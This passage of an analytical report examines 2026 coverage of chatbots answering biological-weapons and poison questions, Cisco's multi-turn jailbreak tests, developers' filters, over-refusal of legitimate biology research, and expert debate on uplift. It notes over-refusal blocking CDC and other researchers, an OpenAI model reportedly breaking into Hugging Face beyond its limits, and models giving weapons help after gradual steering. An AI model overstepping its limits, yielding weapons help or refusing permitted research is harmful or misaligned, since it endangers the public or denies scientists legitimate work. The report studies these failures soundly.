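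One journalist's inference also became a reported fact. Pearl had inferred from the Journal's wording that the questions came from real use. *ChatGPT и создание биологического оружия*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, states that the Journal reported the questions to be real attempts to obtain harmful information, but it opens by saying that the users "tested" the chatbot.

Alongside Cisco's findings, The Next Web, The Decoder and Захарова all mention an incident earlier in July in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web treats it as evidence that models can override their constraints in "both cyber and biological domains". However, the break-in is weak evidence about the biological cases. It was a computer security incident in which a model acted outside its limits without a user's encouragement, whereas in the biological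 cases the model answered a person who was asking for help.

The table lists how the main retellings treated Cisco and what else they brought in.

| Retelling | Date in 2026 | Cisco's five-turn result | Material added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | 27 July | Included, with the May range attached | OpenAI's risk ratings, blocked government health researchers, Hugging Face |
| Pearl (Gizmodo) | 27 July | Left out | Comparison with books, risks from downloadable models |
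| Захарова (Vesti) | 27 July | Left out | Hugging Face |
| 金融界 | 28 July | Included, without Chang's name | Nothing of substance |
| CybersecAsia | 29 July | Credited to unnamed "researchers" | Two US bills, a letter on screening DNA orders |
| Digi.no | 3 August | Left out | Blocked government health researchers, two US bills |
| The Decoder | July | Left out | A lowered risk rating for GPT-5, a study of terrorists' use of chatbots |

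CybersecAsia also changed the number slightly, from within five turns to "about five". It was one of the few outlets to correctly present the finding as separate from the conversations of ChatGPT's users. However, it did not name Cisco, so readers could not know that the researchers worked for a company that sells protection against such attacks.

### The OECD's incident entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, also added the story to its monitor of news about harm from AI. The entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), appeared on 26 July, one day after the investigation. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for the classification, and the OECD warns readers on the page not to report its content as the official view of the organisation or its members.

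The summary does not mention Cisco. It widens the finding from ChatGPT to "AI chatbots, including ChatGPT". It also describes the answers as detailed and accurate but leaves out that this applied to only some of them.

The monitor classified the event as an incident rather than a hazard. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly do so. One reason given in the entry is injury to people's health. But the entry also says that users could "potentially carry out" harmful acts, which fits the definition of a hazard, and none of the retellings mentions anyone hurt by a weapon or poison made with ChatGPT's help. The other reason is a violation of international law on weapons of mass destruction. The treaties prohibit developing and possessing such weapons, and nobody has reported that any of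 these users made one.

"Hazard" therefore looks like the better label on the available evidence. The choice matters because the entry lists death and physical injury among its types of harm, so anyone who uses the database to count cases in which AI has hurt people will include this one unless they read the entry.

### Gizmodo's more sceptical reading

Pearl took the investigation seriously but doubted that chatbots had yet made attackers much more capable, a question of "uplift" that most of the other retellings don't address. The line under the headline reads, "For now, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models". Pearl argued that in the cases known so far, chatbots had mostly given bad actors general advice and encouragement. The main example came from the New York Times, which reported that members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, had asked a chatbot how to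 modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl replied that a good book on off-road riding would probably have worked as well.

The motorcycle example is less convincing as evidence about biology. Motorcycle maintenance is a common skill that is widely written about, and an attacker who gets it wrong can see the fault and try again. Biological work can fail for reasons that a beginner cannot see, and a book cannot respond to a description of what went wrong. In the article by 이, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which studies large-scale risks from AI, worries that an organised terrorist group with skilled staff could use a chatbot to analyse failed experiments and improve the next attempt. This would help people with some expertise more than the high-school student who appears in so many of the articles. The Decoder wrote that chatbots might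 create new risks by providing fast, tailored knowledge, or might only make existing information easier to find.

Pearl's scepticism also applies only to the present. Other developers can train cheaper models on the output of the leading ones and release them for anyone to download, and users can then remove the refusal training. Pearl suggests that determined buyers might be able to get an uncensored version of a powerful 2026 model in perhaps two years, but notes that methods of protecting models against such changes are also improving. The two-year figure is a journalist's guess, but better safeguards on ChatGPT would not remove this risk.

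## What the AI developers said about their safeguards

OpenAI replied to the Wall Street Journal's investigation in general terms, and its reply was about ChatGPT's users, not Cisco's test. A search of the news coverage found no statement from Anthropic or Google about the investigation or the test in July or August 2026. They may have declined to comment, or nobody may have asked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their safeguards on other occasions, and readers can check parts of OpenAI's reply against its documents.

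### OpenAI's reply to the Journal

OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates their safety before release, and reports such requests to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers, according to Pearl. The Journal added that OpenAI can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information, which Pearl takes to be a paraphrase of a spokesperson. 이 reports that OpenAI has since strengthened the safeguards that some users had bypassed.

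The first two statements are consistent with everything the Journal reported, since a model designed to refuse can still sometimes answer. "Identify and disrupt" also fits the banned users, because OpenAI did find them, but some had already received detailed answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document it published with that model, confirms the claim about evaluation. It gives results for two main versions: gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it replies, and gpt-5-main, a faster model that answers most questions. In one test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. On prompts about violence, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time and gpt-5-main 5.2%. On prompts about non-violent crime, the rates were 0.5% and 6.6%.

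These rates are far below the 24.68% that Cisco measured in its multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. The tests measured different things, because OpenAI used jailbreaks it already knew about, while Cisco's attacks adapted to the model's answers. OpenAI ran a separate test with long conversations, but modelled them on ordinary use of its products. Language models graded the answers in both of OpenAI's tests, so its figures raise some of the same doubts about scoring as Cisco's.

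Conley and Chang want developers to publish success rates for each style of multi-turn attack whenever they release a model. They also propose a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as eight of the 15 they tested did. Outsiders would learn more from OpenAI's statement that it evaluates models before release if the statement included such figures.

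### Referrals to the police

OpenAI's statement about the police is harder to reconcile with the Journal's account that OpenAI banned the users without notifying the authorities. Both can be true only if OpenAI judged that none of these users posed a credible danger. That judgment may be right for most of them, because nobody has established how many meant harm, but it is hard to accept for the user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents. The retellings do not include OpenAI's reasons for not reporting that user.

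OpenAI had never promised to refer every such user. In its GPT-5 card, it says only that it may report people who ask for dangerous biological content "in extreme cases". But it also claims that if harmful help gets past the filters, its automated systems and staff will detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. Banning a user who already has the answer and can continue without ChatGPT would not prevent that harm. Somebody outside the company would have to intervene, so the claim depends on OpenAI's willingness to call the police.

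On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the figure is OpenAI's own and comes without a breakdown. The number of biological cases is therefore unknown. Most of the quarter fell after the Journal's article, but determining whether the criticism made OpenAI more willing to report users would require figures for earlier quarters.

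In the same post, OpenAI announced new limits on answers about violence and weapons, to begin within weeks. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. This applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the details are available elsewhere online. OpenAI has thus given up, for this subject, the defence companies often use that anyone could have found a chatbot's information with a search engine.

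Another change, which applies more directly to long conversations, will make ChatGPT more cautious with any information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI is also working on applying the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, and on automated ways to intervene earlier when someone fixates on violence. Bot Mutiny's account does not mention biological weapons specifically, and OpenAI had published no results for the new limits when it announced them.

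### What a "High" rating means

The Next Web reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological and chemical risk. The rating describes a model's capability, not the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place.

The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. Biology and chemistry are one of the three areas it tracks. The framework sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. According to The Decoder, a model that reaches "High" must have these safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient.

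In June 2025 OpenAI described a model with "High" biological capability as one that could meaningfully help "novice actors with basic relevant training" create biological or chemical threats, as quoted by BGR. The company promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had reduced the risks enough, and said it might withhold some features.

*OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the threshold for this category soon. He was more concerned about people reproducing threats that experts already knew well than about entirely new threats.

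The warning proved accurate within weeks, though with a qualification that the press often omitted. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was applying the "High" safeguards as a precaution. It took the same position on GPT-5 in August, applying the rating specifically to gpt-5-thinking. The Decoder later wrote that OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 "because the model could help users with limited education create biological hazards", although OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out.

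A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI still treated its updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as "High" in biology and chemistry, and also in cybersecurity. It gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models it had released earlier. Because "High" has no grades within it, the repeated rating doesn't measure how much more capable the models became in biology over that year.

### Whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating

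According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's investigation, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025 even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. A lower rating could have allowed OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

OpenAI's documents do not confirm it. ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' web pages, compared two versions of OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 card. The sentence about taking a precautionary approach was still on the page in September 2026.

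However, that is weak evidence against the Journal's account. A system card records a decision made at launch, and a company may not update the card if it later changes that decision. The system cards for models OpenAI released in autumn 2025 would be better evidence, because they would show whether OpenAI was still applying the "High" safeguards.

The Decoder's summary also leaves unclear whether the Journal meant that OpenAI kept its safeguards after concluding that GPT-5 fell short of the threshold, or that it relaxed the filters too. The change would have made little difference to users unless OpenAI relaxed the filters, in which case it would have mattered a great deal. OpenAI again treated GPT-5.6 as "High", so any downgrade did not extend to that model.

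### How OpenAI's biological filters work

The GPT-5 card describes the safeguards that a "High" rating triggered. OpenAI based the threshold on its main concern, that its models might help novices acquire, make and use known biological threats. It also prepared for the possibility that the models would directly help experts. These experts are closer to the skilled terrorists who worry Hamza Chaudhry than to the high-school student in the news reports.

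OpenAI sorts biological content into three main categories. The first is weapons-making help that has almost no legitimate use, and OpenAI trains the model to refuse every request in this category. The second, high-risk dual-use biology, includes practical help with designing or growing agents that can reproduce themselves, whether for a vaccine or a weapon. The third, low-risk category covers general scientific explanations that would not enable laboratory work.

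For dual-use questions, OpenAI relies on a method it calls safe-completions. Earlier training taught models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. OpenAI found this unreliable when users hid their purpose. In safe-completion training, it evaluates the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, so the model should give as much help as it safely can whatever the user's motive. This is a sensible response to gradual steering because the model does not have to detect a cover story. But it must still recognise when an answer has become too detailed, and in a long conversation the detail may build up over several answers.

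Two further programs check the conversation at each turn. A fast classifier determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second model, which reasons about the text, categorizes the answer and determines whether the user may see it. The system examines users' messages, the model's exchanges with outside tools and its final answer. OpenAI says the system covers all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

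OpenAI claims in the card that, with all the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it considered. The Journal's account does not disprove this, because nobody has reported severe harm and most of the questions were about poisons. Poisons do not reproduce, so it is unclear how much of what users asked fell within the high-risk categories. The account also does not establish which version of the model answered. The card's description of the filters does not mention gpt-5-main, although this model answered most questions. Still, if specialists were right to call some answers "deadly accurate", the safeguards let through material that OpenAI would have wanted to stop.

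OpenAI has a procedure for assessing and fixing weaknesses that appear after a release, and a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Bounties, which security companies have long used for ordinary software, give people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it privately instead of sharing it. They are less suited to measuring safety, because few reports may mean either that the safeguards are strong or that few skilled people took part. Repairs also tend to be less lasting than in ordinary software, because a model may still fail when someone rewords the same attack.

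### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works similarly to OpenAI's policy. It assigned models to AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for biological laboratories. Nolan reported that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic placed in level 3. Models at this level are powerful enough to pose significant risks, such as helping someone develop weapons, so they require stricter protection.

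Nolan also reports that early versions of Claude 4 followed dangerous instructions, including requests for help in planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic said that it had accidentally left out a set of training data, and that restoring it largely solved the problem. The company found the mistake itself. An outsider could not have predicted it from the policy, which sets out what a safeguard should achieve but cannot guarantee that the training went as planned.

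By autumn 2026 Anthropic distinguished two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns existing weapons, much like OpenAI's concern with known threats, and the higher one concerns new weapons. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Cisco tested neither model in May; the newest Claude models in its sample were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

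At the end of that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost because it did not consider its filters good enough for future models. The pause does not withdraw models already on sale. "Misuse" also covers much more than biology, including cyberattacks, so the announcement is not an admission that the biological filters in particular had failed.

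The pause also does not seem to have been a late reply to Cisco. It came four months after the July reports, and Amodei said no incident had prompted a training delay he announced at the same time. By then, Anthropic had disclosed the misuse cases involving its own users that CBS News reported in September.

### Google, Amazon and xAI

Of the three companies in the July result, Google fared worst in Cisco's figures. Multi-turn attacks succeeded about three times as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against the most vulnerable OpenAI or Anthropic model. Google has not replied, so it is unclear whether it disputes the scoring, has fixed the weakness or relies on other safeguards in the Gemini app.

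The five-turn result in July did not involve Amazon's or xAI's chatbots. The Next Web included both companies in its story by also citing the May range, but the article has no comment from either. Neither immediately answered Cybersecurity Dive's questions about the May report.

According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers responded to other press investigations of chatbots and biological weapons by saying that many of the tests used older models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests. They also said the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. These were not replies to the July reports, but the companies could make the same arguments again.

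The argument about older models has some merit against Cisco's May report, since OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 by July. But developers replace their models every few months, and a careful test takes time to run and publish, so the same objection would apply to almost any independent test. A company could address it by repeating the test on its current model and publishing the result.

### Which safeguards Cisco's May tests would have met

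Cisco tested base models through a programming interface, so its results do not cover products with content filters or system prompts, which are standing instructions that a company adds to a conversation. The tests therefore left out several of the safeguards that the developers emphasise.

| Safeguard | Would the May tests have met it? |
|---|---|
| Refusal training and safe-completions | Yes, because they are part of the model |
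| OpenAI's two-stage biological filter | Unclear, and only for attacks about biology |
| Account monitoring and bans | Possibly, if the developers had not approved the tests |
| Referral to the police | No, because it does not block an answer |
| Bug bounties | No, although they may have led to earlier repairs in the models |
| OpenAI's limits after warning signs | No, because OpenAI announced them in October |
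| Anthropic's release pause | No, because Anthropic announced it in November |

OpenAI says its two-stage filter covers all "production traffic" to its reasoning models. It sells access to those models through its programming interface, so the term may include requests like Cisco's. But the GPT-5 card describes an earlier model than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the two larger ones Cisco tested. Even a perfect biological filter would have barely changed GPT-5.4's overall rate, because most of Cisco's attacks concerned other subjects.

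In principle, account monitoring should have detected Cisco's team, which sent each model more than 2,000 hostile requests, far more than an ordinary customer would. But a company may take days to ban an account, and it may exempt security researchers whose work it knows about.

If Cisco ran its July test on the ordinary ChatGPT app with a reasoning model, it had to get past both the model's training and the two-stage filter within five turns. That would be a serious failure of the safeguards if the answers contained practical help. If they contained only general explanations, which OpenAI places in its low-risk category, the filter may have worked as OpenAI intended. Cisco could settle this by letting biologists compare the answers with OpenAI's categories, without making the answers public.

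## Blocking dangerous questions without blocking biologists

The July coverage of Cisco's result also discussed the opposite problem of safeguards that stop legitimate work. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and called the balancing act "structural, not solvable".

### The CDC researchers and the hantavirus outbreak

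The Next Web's account of the CDC case is one sentence long and names no source. The researchers were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous virus that people usually catch from rodents. The article leaves out the date, the version of Claude and the question they asked. A search of the news coverage found no first-hand account and no response from Anthropic.

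It is hard to say what went wrong without knowing what the researchers asked. If they wanted ordinary facts about the virus, this was over-refusal. If they wanted laboratory details that Anthropic withholds from anyone it has not vetted, the safeguard worked as designed, and the problem was that Claude could not verify who was asking.

The outbreak itself is better documented. At a briefing on 24 June, CDC (2026) described helping to bring exposed passengers back to Nebraska, tracing other US residents who might have caught the virus, and sending scientists to Argentina. This is probably the outbreak The Next Web meant.

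CDC staff also lost access to Claude for a reason unrelated to biology. According to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, disabled its employees' accounts after President Trump declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If that ban was in force during the outbreak, the researchers must have reached Claude another way, which The Next Web does not explain.

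An ordinary user's experience makes the CDC story more plausible. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The filters paused the chat, with a notice that the model's extra safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and an offer to use an older model instead. This is one person's report of one question, but the question was very general.

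### Two companies' choices about how much to refuse

OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. The summary doesn't name the executives, date the instruction, or define "too often".

The instruction may have been reasonable. Over-refusal harms people, and OpenAI was already training its models to give partial answers instead of flat refusals. But refusals also annoy paying customers, and the Journal reported that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. To judge whether the executives were careless, we would need to know if OpenAI measured how many more dangerous answers a less restrictive model would give. The summary omits this.

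By contrast, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a question, the system passes it to a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 5, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its tests had shown Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

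pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the filter, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the rules that define harmful content, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now help users with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so by Anthropic's account professional biologists cannot yet use the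 model for their research.

The 85% figure measures only false alarms, which a developer can also reduce by letting more dangerous questions through. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate for either version.

### Why an accurate filter mostly stops honest people

An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms are so hard to avoid. Suppose users ask a chatbot 10 million biology questions, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones.

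The filter stops 95 malicious questions (0.95 × 100) and about 50,000 legitimate ones (0.005 × 9,999,900), so about one blocked question in 527 is malicious. The proportion is this low, even though the filter is accurate by most standards, because legitimate questions outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. Even if the filter caught all 100 malicious questions, it would still block about 50,000 legitimate ones. Reducing these false alarms by 85%, as Anthropic did with its fallbacks, would leave about 7,500.

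The filter can still be worth using. It blocks about 526 legitimate questions for each malicious one, but a developer might accept that if a wrongful block delays a student by a few minutes and a missed question could contribute to an epidemic. The student is delayed even less if the system falls back to a weaker model that answers the question. The tradeoff is worse for a virologist, whose questions may set off the filter every day.

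**Reading whole conversations.** Suppose the same questions come in 2 million conversations of five questions each, and 20 of those conversations are malicious throughout. A filter that judges whole conversations with the same error rates catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 10,000 others. Those contain 50,000 legitimate questions, so this is no improvement. Judging whole conversations helps only if the extra context makes the filter more accurate. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of conversations, it blocks only 10,000 legitimate questions.

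Judging questions in context should help against the gradual steering that Cisco used. It may help biologists less, because a virologist can ask many dual-use questions in a normal working day, and together they can look worse than any one of them does alone.

**Vetting users.** Suppose professional biologists ask 1 million of the 10 million questions but suffer 40,000 of the 50,000 wrongful blocks, because their questions most resemble dangerous ones. If the developer verifies the biologists who ask 80% of those questions and exempts them from the filter, wrongful blocks fall by 32,000, to 18,000. But if five of the malicious questions come from verified users, the filter never checks those five, and it stops about 90 malicious questions instead of 95.

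Those five could matter more than the other 95, since a trained biologist is more likely to be able to use the answer. Developers can reduce this risk by loosening the filter for verified users rather than removing it, and by continuing to monitor their accounts.

### How well real models tell the difference

Tests on research tasks suggest that current models are much worse than the filter in the example at telling hazardous requests from routine ones. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like research but concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Depending on the combination, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of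 the hazardous ones.

The combination that refused 74% of the routine work therefore refused at most 62% of the hazardous work. It turned away legitimate scientists more often than disguised attackers. The test was severe because the hazardous tasks were meant to be hard to recognise, but a determined attacker would disguise requests in the same way.

A high refusal rate is thus poor evidence of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models, compares sets of three prompts that describe the same task and differ only in the biological target and its official risk class. Among its measures is Youden's J, a standard statistic for how well a test separates two groups:

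J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect filter scores 1. The invented filter above scores 0.95 − 0.005, or 0.945. A model that refuses everything has a 100% refusal rate but scores 0, the same as one that answers everything. The most restrictive combination in the study by Wintermute and colleagues scores −0.12 at best.

*RefusalBench* also points out that AI companies now compete on low false-refusal rates but have no shared evidence for their claims about scientific work. Anthropic's 85% is one such claim. If companies published both shares for the same set of prompts, customers could see whether a new model had become better at telling dangerous questions from legitimate ones or just refused less often.

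### Access for verified scientists

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes how its author ran into restrictions on a question about vaccine design, and asks whether a model could deduce a good intention. The text of a question cannot establish the user's intention on its own, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded programmes that check the user instead.

OpenAI has two levels of access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use the company's general models for legitimate biology. Applicants must prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. Members must name a person to oversee access, have controls against misuse by their own staff, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend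 them at its sole discretion.

The second level is for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised research model that OpenAI announced in April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply. They need an Enterprise or Business agreement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, while academic laboratories have a separate plan open only to US universities. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and offers early access to federal agencies.

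By 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. Its current Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals looser safeguards on several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, these include its strongest model, which it offers only to vetted organisations. A separate plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories also requires verification, but when Anthropic described it in August in *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists on the plan could still use only the less capable Opus models.

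Some critics want the companies to require these checks for much more information. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has consulted for both companies, argues that they should restrict a broader range of biological information to approved users, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. In the example, people without approval would be wrongly blocked more often, and many would have no easy way to get approved. A student working alone has no institution to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may have nobody to run the staff controls OpenAI requires.

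The companies also have wide discretion over who gets access. Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*), so it now does research itself while setting the terms on which other laboratories can use its models.

Verification doesn't establish what a scientist intends to do. CBS News reported that the people Anthropic blocked in September for work that could support biological weapons were scientists. Exemptions can also grow very large. Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapon classifiers, its main biological filter, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Those contractors were not part of the scientists' programme.

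### Is the dilemma "structural, not solvable"?

The Next Web argues that making models refuse biological questions "cripples legitimate research", and that making them helpful to scientists also makes them helpful to everyone else.

Some evidence supports the first part. *BioTIER* (2026), a test that measures both kinds of error in biology, cites OR-Bench, a study of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. But it also cites FalseReject, in which further training on structured reasoning reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe. The correlation across models shows what developers have managed so far, and better training can still improve on it. Anthropic's August update also suggests this, since most of the fallbacks it removed involved questions that were never dangerous.

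As Anthropic notes, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. An honest researcher and an attacker may therefore need the same answer to the same question. Even a classifier that understood text perfectly could not tell two identical questions apart, so The Next Web is right that the problem is structural in these cases.

The second part assumes that a developer must treat all its users alike, but verified access lets a developer treat them differently. It serves two groups badly: honest people who cannot get verified, and members of the public whom a malicious insider might harm. Developers can reduce the risk to one group only by increasing the risk to the other. The CDC's researchers belong to neither group. They work for a well-known public agency whose work is on OpenAI's list of approved uses, and a developer could have verified them before the outbreak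 began.

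## Biosecurity experts on whether chatbot answers help anyone build a weapon

Named biosecurity experts have said little on record about the July findings themselves. The Next Web names only Amy Chang, a security researcher at Cisco, in its coverage of the five-turn result. The specialists who judged some of ChatGPT's answers accurate are anonymous.

Experts had argued publicly three months earlier about whether such answers help anyone build a weapon, when The New York Times published its investigation *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* in April 2026. Scientists had given the newspaper more than a dozen of their chatbot conversations, and it showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity.

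### The view that chatbots lower a real barrier

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a dangerous pathogen resist treatment, then proposed a way to release it that would kill many people with little risk of being caught. Relman was most disturbed that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company later added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, so outsiders cannot check how the released version behaves.

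Search engines and books help people who already know what to look for, and beginners often don't. Relman's experience suggests that a chatbot could supply some of the judgment they lack by suggesting the next question unprompted. But Relman could recognise a good answer because he is an expert. A beginner might not be able to tell it from a wrong answer worded just as confidently.

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who co-wrote the 2023 classroom study, has tested chatbots for years. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. It gave accurate instructions, including which materials to buy, and a colleague took the unassembled pieces to a meeting at the White House. The demonstration concerned access to information and materials. It did not show whether a novice could build the pathogen, because Esvelt is a trained biologist and did not build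 it himself.

Some of the newer conversations Esvelt shared show that chatbots can be inconsistent about what they refuse. ChatGPT declined to model how biological material would spread through the air, saying the information was too easy to misuse, then modelled it for pollen anyway. In another, Claude offered a recipe for a toxin meant for rodents. Esvelt said a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily, which is again a claim about someone with training.

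Google's Deep Research gave a scientist who asked to remain anonymous 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The scientist found errors but thought the instructions could still significantly help a malicious person. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the models' safeguards to "a flimsy wooden fence".

Most experts still consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely, according to The New York Times, which counts a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small. Their concern is that a successful attack could kill millions, so even a small increase in the number of people capable of one matters. Dozens of experts told the newspaper that AI is one of several advances that have enlarged this group. Scientific protocols are now online, companies sell synthetic DNA to consumers, and private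 laboratories take on outsourced work. A chatbot can help someone coordinate all of this, which makes its contribution hard to separate from that of the other advances.

### The view that laboratory work is still the obstacle

Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, compares viruses to the world's finest clocks. He doubts that an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. Other sceptics told the newspaper that chatbots only repeat what is already on the internet, and that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on experience.

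Palacios added, however, that he was concerned about AI in the hands of experienced people. This narrows his disagreement with Relman and Esvelt, because the watch comparison is about amateurs, while much of what worries Esvelt would require a biologist to carry out.

Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, said that a major problem for experienced people is turning a virus into a weapon, not necessarily making it. He thought the chatbots' logistical answers could help skilled biologists refine a plan. A novice with the same answers would still lack a pathogen to spread. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic".

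At least one criminal case involves someone with scientific training. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician, accusing him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and of trying to extract the poison ricin. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already accessible online. The case is evidence that a suspected attacker thought a chatbot worth consulting, but it is unknown whether the chatbot helped him more than a search engine would have.

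### The companies' replies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the newspaper that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. She said that Anthropic accepted some over-refusal to be cautious. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the airborne-spread example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said that its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with an older version of Gemini and found the information public and harmless. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus instructions.

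The reply that the information was public covers only individual facts, but Relman and Hanke were struck by how the chatbots selected and combined them. The reply that the answers lacked detail is stronger, because a plan that leaves out a critical step may be useless. But the newspaper had good reason to withhold the most sensitive material, so the public has to decide whether to trust the companies' biologists or the newspaper's. The companies sell the chatbots, and the newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, so both have an interest in the outcome.

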